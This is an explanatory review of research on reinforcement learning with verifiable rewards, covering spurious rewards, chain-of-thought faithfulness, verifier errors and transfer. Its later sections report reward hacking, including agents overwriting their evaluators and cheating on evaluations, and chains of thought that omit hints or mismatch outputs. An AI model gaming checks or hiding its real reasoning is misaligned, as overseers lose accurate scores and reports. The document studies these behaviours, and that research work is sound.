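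Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model did much better without the chat format used in the experiments. Its starting score was therefore misleadingly low, and some of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format.

Memorisation doesn't explain everything, however. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the experiment on logic tasks that showed no sign of having leaked into the training data. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

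| Test | Before training | Random reward | Correct reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (probably leaked) | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Made-up operations (familiar kind of task) | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Ciphers (unfamiliar) | 4.8% | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| SynLogic puzzles (unfamiliar) | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% |

Random rewards doubled the score on the made-up operations, a task the model could often solve given several attempts. On unfamiliar tasks, random rewards did little or nothing, while correct rewards still produced large gains. *Mirage or Method?* concludes that the effect of random rewards depends on how capable the model already is at the task, whether or not it has seen the test.

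The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the ICML conference recommends training with a spurious reward as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. The gain beyond the control is what accurate checking contributed. Accurate checking contributed 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained in the original experiment on MATH-500, and 32.4 of 41.1 on the SynLogic puzzles in *Mirage or Method?*. A gain beyond the control still doesn't prove that the model has a new ability, since accurate rewards may just be better at picking out a good method that the model rarely used before.

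### Evidence for new abilities

To show that training has added an ability, researchers need fresh problems that the base model fails even with many attempts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues came close to this with randomly generated arithmetic expressions containing fractions, squares and cubes. Exact answers were too rare to learn from, so the reward measured how close an answer was. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on average than the best of its base model's 16 attempts, on both 5-step and 10-step expressions. Random rewards produced no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues think the model carried over its accuracy on single steps to long calculations. Sixteen attempts is a weaker test than 256, though, and a Llama model given the same training did not beat its base model's best of 16.

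The distinction between adding abilities and making existing ones reliable is less clear for long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. Only the reliability of each step has changed, but the improvement would look like a new ability in any feasible pass@k test, and it amounts to one for someone who wants the task done.

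Yuan and colleagues make a similar argument in a 2025 paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They hold that a model that can carry out operations f and g needs a further skill to apply f to the result of g, and that reinforcement learning can teach it. This fits model-based understanding fairly well, which concerns how the parts of a subject depend on one another. A model that can combine operations it has only used separately has at least learned something about how they fit together. But the combinations have to be new to the model, because otherwise it may be recalling them.

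Another argument is that most experiments stop too early. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes unusually long training with a drift penalty and periodic resets. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team reports solutions that sampling from the base model alone could not reach, with the largest gains where the base model was weakest. Tu and colleagues retested the team's 1.5-billion-parameter model under standard conditions. It scored 45.6% on AIME 2024, compared with the reported 48.1%, and 33.9% on AIME 2025, slightly above the reported figure. On Minerva it scored nearly 9 points lower than reported. These pass@1 scores confirm much of the improvement but don't test the claim about unreachable solutions. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new patterns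 of reasoning but acknowledged a loss in pass@k. In the longer run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling, which shows that extra training steps are not enough by themselves.

The largest reported gains at high k come from a method that directly addresses all-failed groups. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sort the training problems by how many attempts the model needs to solve them, up to 256. They choose 20 problems near the limit of its ability: ten that it solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it does not solve within 256. They train the model on a stronger "teacher" model's solutions to these problems, then apply ordinary GRPO to problems selected for their difficulty. They run the whole cycle three times.

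Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, RLVR with 20 teacher solutions per round raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain was measured on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 combined, so at least some of the newly solved problems were outside the training set. Reinforcement learning can't be given all the credit, because the teacher's solutions are a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to extend what a model can solve. But 20 solutions per round is very little distillation. Plausibly, the teacher gave the model its first few successes on a kind of problem, and reinforcement learning could then build on them.

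These results suggest that ordinary RLVR on small models mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but that it can add new ones when training supplies some successes on problems the base model almost never solves. This is a weaker claim than that of Yue and colleagues, who treat the base model as an upper bound on what current methods can achieve.

### From small open models to frontier models

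Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues say that cost has kept most RLVR studies within this range. Results could differ for the strongest models, known as frontier models, but it isn't obvious in which direction.

A more capable base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, so fewer of its groups of attempts fail completely and training has more successes to build on. That would make new abilities more likely. But Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, and they suspect that larger models have more knowledge from earlier training that reinforcement learning can bring out. If so, an even larger share of a frontier model's gain might come from abilities it already had.

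The training also differs. In most of these experiments, a model wrote one response to a mathematics problem and received one mark. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model that acts, receives the result and tries again might produce sequences of actions and results unlike anything its base model would have written, but they did not test this. Frontier models now work as agents on software tasks that can take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks have many steps, so better reliability on each step could turn near-certain failure into frequent success, as in the 50-step example.

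Companies rarely release the base models behind their best systems, so outside researchers can seldom compare the two. When a frontier model solves a new and difficult problem, nobody can tell without its base model how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning. Even if researchers had the base model and it failed in 256 attempts, that would not show that it could not solve the problem.

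## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A reasoning model can write a fluent chain of thought that has little to do with how it gets its answers. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and the base model has already learned from human text what good reasoning looks like. Reading the chain of thought therefore may not show what the model understands.

A chain of thought can be judged in three separate ways: whether its steps are correct, whether the model's answer depends on them, and whether a reader can recover the answer from them. The earlier example of summing the primes below 20 shows how these can differ. A model that has memorised 77 might still list the eight primes and add them up. The steps are correct and a reader could get 77 from them, but the model would have answered 77 anyway. If a model counts 1 as a prime, gets 78 and gives that as its answer,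 the answer depends on the steps, but the steps are wrong. A model that writes only that it will find the primes and add them has written nothing false, but the reader still has to do the whole calculation.

Wen and colleagues counted only answers with sound reasoning, but checking that the steps are correct can't show whether the model used them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies everything that affected the model's answer and correctly describes how. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought rely on the chain as an account of what happens inside the model.

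### Measuring dependence and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how RLVR changes the other two properties. Their score for dependence is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the chain short after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record how probable its original answer now is:

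CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose the model gives 77 a probability of 0.9 at the end of the chain. If the probability was 0.1 for the first half and 0.9 from then on, the CIR is about 0.27. If it was already 0.85 at the start and changed little, the CIR is below 0.01.

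Averaging can make CIR low even when the model needed some of its written reasoning. A model that works out the answer in the first tenth of the chain and spends the rest checking it would have a CIR of only about 0.05, although it could not have reached the answer without that first tenth.

The second score, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the chain. Software deletes the answer from the chain, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to reach a conclusion from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two conclusions match and 0 if they differ. Yu and colleagues call this test permissive because a chain can pass with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

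### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions but had no RLVR training. They trained it separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and calculations, with 20,000 examples per task.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the written reasoning short made little difference to the answer. Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores.

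On advanced geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes and equations of lines, and both scores rose. On a task that involved rotating, mirroring and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the chains shrank to vague plans. The most extreme case was a Llama model of similar size trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle. By the end of training, its chain read "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

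Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The 50-point boundary isn't sharp, though. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Much of the research on RLVR uses competition mathematics, so the written reasoning in those experiments may matter more than the results on puzzles suggest.

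Yu and colleagues suspected that the model learned some tasks without using its written reasoning because it didn't need to. They trained it again on the same tasks, this time making it answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the version that wrote out its reasoning scored 5.3 points lower, on average, than the version that didn't. On the other tasks it scored 18 points higher. So the model could learn some tasks entirely within the network, and on those tasks the chain was a by-product. This result is little evidence of how well the model had learned a task such as rotating a grid, but it does mean that reading the chain is a poor way to find out.

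### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

The first remedy was to train the model on good reasoning before RLVR. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers, then applied RLVR as before.

| Worked solutions | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
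| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model could evidently use written reasoning on these tasks, but RLVR alone had not trained it to do so.

The second remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a correct answer. Raising one score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Copying the question into the chain might raise a model's sufficiency score without improving its reasoning, so they also deleted any paraphrase of the question before scoring, and the gains remained. Neither reward improved accuracy on tasks that the model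 could hardly solve.

The second remedy made the chains more useful to readers but barely changed accuracy. A reward for causal importance may even teach a model to rely on text it would not otherwise need.

### When larger models settle on an answer

Yu and colleagues worked with small models and short chains. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They stopped each chain at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: with a probe on its activations, by making it answer immediately, and by asking another language model whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

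On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the first two methods predicted the answer well from early in the chain, long before the text revealed it. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the answer was over 90% from the first step.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy grew as the chain went on. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two sets was smaller, with 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions. So how much a model's answer depends on its written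 reasoning can vary from question to question, and on some questions the reasoning contributes little.

The study is also relevant to the "wait" and "aha" moments that became more common during R1-Zero's training. In R1's answers to recall questions, these moments occurred about half as often per step when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout as when it didn't. They seem somewhat connected to real uncertainty, although they did not consistently coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

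Boppana and colleagues attribute the pattern to the reward. Relevant and accurate statements usually help a model reach the right answer, so training encourages them. An outcome reward does nothing to encourage a model to be brief or to state that it has already settled on an answer.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to use an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision from a model's activations before the model had produced any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often contained reasons for the new decision rather than objections to it.

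### Hints that go unmentioned

Another way to test a chain is to add a hint to the question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain mentions it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* did this with six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or a clue in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint changed the answer, only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it. Training on outcome rewards raised these rates modestly and then stopped helping. When a model was trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, its chains mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

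A model can also build its written reasoning around a hint. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, with an intermediate value of 0.8. Tracing the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a value that would lead to it.

Results for newer models vary widely. Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that they acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. These figures depend on how responses are classified, and three methods applied to the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. They also depend on whether a person reads the chain or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced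 the model. In 55.4% of them, the chain mentioned the hint but the final answer shown to the user did not. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

Frontier models can also produce output that doesn't match their reasoning. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a set of forum notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, this happened in 65% of the test cases where the model continued to compromise a piece of research, compared with 5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

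Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain may be incomplete rather than false when it leaves out a hint, because any short account of a computation spread across a network has to omit something. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of chains failed the hint test. Many of those chains passed other tests, such as whether the answer changed when they replaced the chain with three dots. The unmentioned hint had often affected the answer partly through the chain, by changing what the model wrote.

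They also sampled more responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it reached about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, extra samples barely raised this chance. The objection is therefore strongest for hints that a person might naturally mention. Even then, a reader who sees only one chain may not see the hint mentioned.

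There is also direct evidence that models' explanations contain useful information. In Mayne, Kang and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations unconnected to the model's decisions should not have helped.

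### Good Go moves with wrong explanations

The game of Go lets researchers compare a system's skill with its explanations. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built LoGos, a language model that analyses a Go position in words and then picks a move. It first learned from 10 million positions analysed by KataGo, 100,000 human commentaries and general reasoning examples. GRPO training then rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for estimating the chance of winning accurately, but not for giving correct explanations.

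The larger version chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of 1,000 test positions. A version of KataGo that imitates top amateurs and professionals managed 87.8%. Ma and colleagues then had Go players judge both the moves and the explanations, and report that 96.5% of the moves were accurate while 55.6% of the explanations were correct. The counts behind these percentages add up to 226 responses:

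| Explanation | Move correct | Move incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

By these counts, 55.3% of the explanations were correct, or 55.5% among the correct moves, so the published figure is very slightly off. Most of the other explanations were ambiguous. The judges considered the explanation wrong for only 37 of the 218 correct moves, or 17%. The ambiguous explanations included remarks such as that a move gives a player a solid base, which is hard to dispute but not very informative.

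The judges are a weakness of the study. The main text describes them as several top amateurs, while the appendix refers to more than twenty amateur enthusiasts. Amateurs may miss faults in a professional-level move and may disagree about what counts as a correct explanation.

Some of the errors were clear, however. LoGos correctly chose the point D17 but called it a "star point", which is the name for the neighbouring point D16. In another position, it described a stone as a "knight's move" away when the stone was two points along the same line. These are failures to connect words with the board, so they are also evidence about semantic understanding. The style of the responses is another reason not to treat them as records of a thought process. One describes the writer gently waving a fan before going through the options.

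Still, Ma and colleagues did not test whether the moves depended on the explanations, and some of the written analysis seems to help. When they replaced the worked analyses in the Go training data with bare moves, a smaller LoGos stayed below 50% accuracy even after reinforcement learning, compared with 88% for the usual method. The variations that LoGos writes out may contribute to its choice of move even when the commentary around them is wrong.

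*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) found an even wider gap in a small model trained to explain code. A classifier could extract the correct facts about the code from the activations for the explanation with 98.6% accuracy, while the explanation described unrelated algorithms. The study used no reinforcement learning, so outcome rewards can't be the only cause of such gaps.

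### People also explain their skills badly

A wrong explanation does not prove that the ability behind it is missing, because people also give wrong explanations for things they can do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe the processes behind their own judgements and instead explain them using the context and general beliefs about how people make decisions. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly switched the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

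Language models make a similar mistake when they explain their arithmetic. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying digits. Barez and colleagues recount that the network had instead combined features that calculate with a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Nisbett and Wilson would expect a person to give the textbook account in much the same way, and the model could still add despite describing its method wrongly.

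There is some evidence that models can also judge reasoning better than they write it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected answers in which a model reached the right result through a plainly illogical step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown its own answers in a separate conversation, found an illogical step in all 13 that people had confirmed as flawed. But it also raised 40 false alarms on the 69 questions, which makes finding all 13 less impressive.

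Like people, a system can have a good internal model of Go and describe it badly, so LoGos's wrong explanations are only weak evidence against model-based understanding. They count more against explanatory understanding, which requires being able to say why a move is good. The comparison with people also weakens correct explanations as evidence of understanding, since people and models can both give a standard explanation without having used it.

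The comparison with Johansson's participants is imperfect in a way that favours the models. The participants gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons could not have influenced the choice. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can be part of the work, like a calculation on paper. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, its chain of thought can be better evidence of how it reached the answer than a person's recollection of how they reached theirs.

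## What can be checked and how far the gains reach

RLVR needs a verifier, and different verifiers give very different kinds of evidence that the work is right. The same reward of 1 can go to a number that matches an answer key, a program that passes its tests, a proof that satisfies a proof checker, or an essay that another model approves. Many tasks people want help with have no good verifier, so the value of the training also depends on whether its gains carry over to those tasks.

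### Four kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What a pass guarantees | What it leaves unchecked | How wrong work can pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer matching | The final answer agrees with the key | The working, and the key itself | A lucky guess, mistakes that cancel out, an error in the key |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Every other input | Code that fits only the tested inputs or alters the tests |
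| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended | A mistranslated or trivially true statement |
| Second model as judge | The judge approved the response | Whatever the judge overlooked | Text of a kind that the judge tends to approve |

Answer matching often rejects correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matching programs on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. Such a program may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The programs rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers.

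A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit that gave four set-ups of common mathematics checkers the same correct answers, written in different ways. The set-ups accepted between 54% and 95% of them. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, so 12,346 would pass for 12,345.

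### Code that fits only its tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The verifier runs four tests: 2000 and 2024 should return True, and 1900 and 2023 should return False. This program passes all four:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
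```

It contains no rule at all. For the years 2000 to 2099 it gives the right result 77 times out of 100, because most years are not leap years, but it misses 23 of the 25 leap years. More tests would easily expose it. If the verifier also tried 20 random years from that century, the program would have less than a 1% chance of passing. But a different program would pass those tests too:

```python
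def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900
```

This one is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 2100. It has half of the real rule, plus a patch for the one exception in the tests. Benny adjusted his fraction rules to fit the answer key in much the same way.

The tests in standard benchmarks have had similar gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@k scores fell by as much as 29%. In another study, researchers searched for wrong solutions that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software. They found one for 28.5% of the tasks they sampled. Better tests are hard to write. When language models wrote tests for such repairs, 62% of the tests rejected the correct repair.

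A checker can also fail to test the main point of a task. In one set of logic problems, a model had to find a rule that explained some labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels came out right. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard problems. A high score on these problems would therefore be poor evidence of model-based understanding, because a model can get one without finding the rule that describes how the features and labels depend on one another.

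### Proof checkers and model judges

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof, so neither a lucky guess nor a pair of mistakes that cancel out can pass. The weak point is the translation of the problem into Lean. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally limits the statement to even numbers above 2 and below 4. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true and a very short proof passes.

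Such mistakes occur in practice. According to Gupta and Joshi, an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, and the auditors proved 398 of them mechanically. Some statements were empty, like the one above, and others were impossible to prove. Lean still gives the strongest guarantee of the four if someone has checked the statement.

A second language model can judge work that the other verifiers cannot handle. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong judge mattered most in training when the answers were harder to check than plain numbers. But model judges also make more mistakes. In one study on MATH-500, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a matching program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

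*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on almost 4,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, where a judge has to know, for instance, that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same substance. A model trained specifically for judging was the most accurate, at 96% in chemistry and 89% overall. But specialised judges tended to reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms, while general-purpose models accepted more of those answers and also more wrong ones.

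*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that well-known commercial models used as judges sometimes pass a response consisting of a single punctuation mark, although the team's own judges almost never did. Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

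### How training finds the flaws

The harm that a verifier's errors do depends on whether a model can learn to cause them. Suppose a verifier errs at random, accepting wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejecting right ones with probability ρ⁻. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds the average reward for a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

For the matching program on MATH-500, J is 0.90, and for the judge it is 0.50. If their errors were random, the judge would provide a little over half as strong a signal, and training would mostly just take longer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier gave reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% under accurate rewards. (A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so this tolerance varies.)

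Verifier errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier for some arithmetic problems wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The trained model answered 0.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate verifier. This can happen because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong but one contains the word, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the word appears more often in later groups. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not learn it, because it offered too little advantage over other attempts.

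Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a flaw in the check without doing the task. It also happens when nobody planted the flaw. With one model judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Huang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how easily it could be exploited. Some judges made more accurate by extra training were easier to exploit than ordinary language models. A judge that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning showed no sign of being exploited.

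Agents that can edit files can pass the check more directly, by changing it. In another experiment from the survey, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and its success rate on the real task fell to 1.2%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating rates of current agents in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating also depends on the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which a third of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

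The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may appear to have an ability when it has exploited the task. A score earned by cheating is not evidence that the model has the ability, though the model may still have it, since a model may take a shortcut on a task it could do properly.

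### From checked tasks to unchecked ones

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that many that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter most. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

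These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions and the other with GRPO, rewarding correct answers in its own attempts. The table shows average scores on four tests of each type.

| Type of test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
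| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The published average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning is 60.0%, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%. Other changes are harder to interpret. The planning score rose from 10.7% to more than 65% with either method, which suggests that the base model had partly been failing to answer in the required form. The fine-tuned model scored only 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up claims. Guessing would have scored far higher, because HaluEval normally asks for a yes or a no,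 so the model had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. The comparison is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning does little damage to other abilities than it is evidence that mathematical skill spreads to them.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning changing the network less than fine-tuning does, but this can't be the whole explanation. On mathematics, their measure of how far the activations moved was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after fine-tuning. On the tasks with little reasoning, where the scores differed most, the two values were close, at 36.9 and 38.2.

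In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verifier is responsible for the gains at all. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. For one copy, the prompts were mathematics problems and a verifier scored the answers. For another, they were ordinary chat requests and, as in RLHF, a model trained on human preferences scored the responses. This reward model never had access to an answer key.

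| Test | Base model | Mathematics with a verifier | Chat with a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

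Training on mathematics problems with checked answers helped a great deal with programming and somewhat with open-ended requests, but not with graduate-level science. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checked problems, from many subjects, scored about the same on open-ended requests.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that training without an answer key improved mathematics and programming almost as much as RLVR did. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned something about correctness. Both kinds of training may also have mostly brought out abilities that the base model already had, as in the experiments with random rewards. The verifier had a clear advantage only on the hardest mathematics, and a short run on a small model may not show how much that advantage grows with longer training.

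There is also some negative transfer. RLVR rewards guessing, and this habit may carry over to factual questions. Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 such questions unanswered, while R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both models attempted, at 34.6% compared with 27.5%. The ordinary version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered and the version trained by reinforcement learning left 63, but their accuracy on the questions both attempted was practically the same. A version trained only to imitate R1's solutions behaved similarly, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

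Evidence on whether training helps models follow instructions is mixed. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which training for long reasoning made models worse at following instructions, and another in which RLVR made them better.

### Marcus and Frank on why mathematics may be special

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, called the result amazing but argued that the success would not carry over to most other fields. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, points out that the work relied on the proof assistant Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that at least hundreds of people wrote in Lean's language over several years. Medicine,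 business and robotics have nothing comparable, and a library of mathematics would presumably be of little use there. Lean and mathlib also depend on formal verification, which is straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere. Marcus adds that Alpöge guided the work for months, and that current AI could not have done it alone.

He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he describes as an impressive, special-purpose use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

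The astrophysicist Adam Frank made a related argument a month earlier in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026). He argues that mathematics, like chess, lies entirely within formal rules, so it was always going to suit machines that apply such rules step by step. The rest of science, he says, starts with experiments, whose results nobody can work out in advance, and most of what it studies, such as planets, living things and societies, can't be derived from axioms. He thinks one has to live in the physical and social world even to know what these things are and why they raise questions. This last claim is about semantic understanding as much as performance.

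### How well the replies work

Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about medicine. In the Riemann work, the specialised parts were the tools. This weakens Marcus's comparison but doesn't defeat his argument, because a model can be useful in many fields and still get its best results in the one with the best checker. AlphaZero may be a closer parallel, because its single method mastered three games but needed the exact rules of each.

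A checker supplies rewards during training, and the transfer studies suggest that some of what a model learns from them is useful on other tasks. A checker also catches mistakes while the model works, before the next step builds on them. A model used in a field without a checker may keep what it learned in training, but it loses this protection. Marcus's argument is therefore strongest for long projects in which an early undetected error would ruin everything after it.

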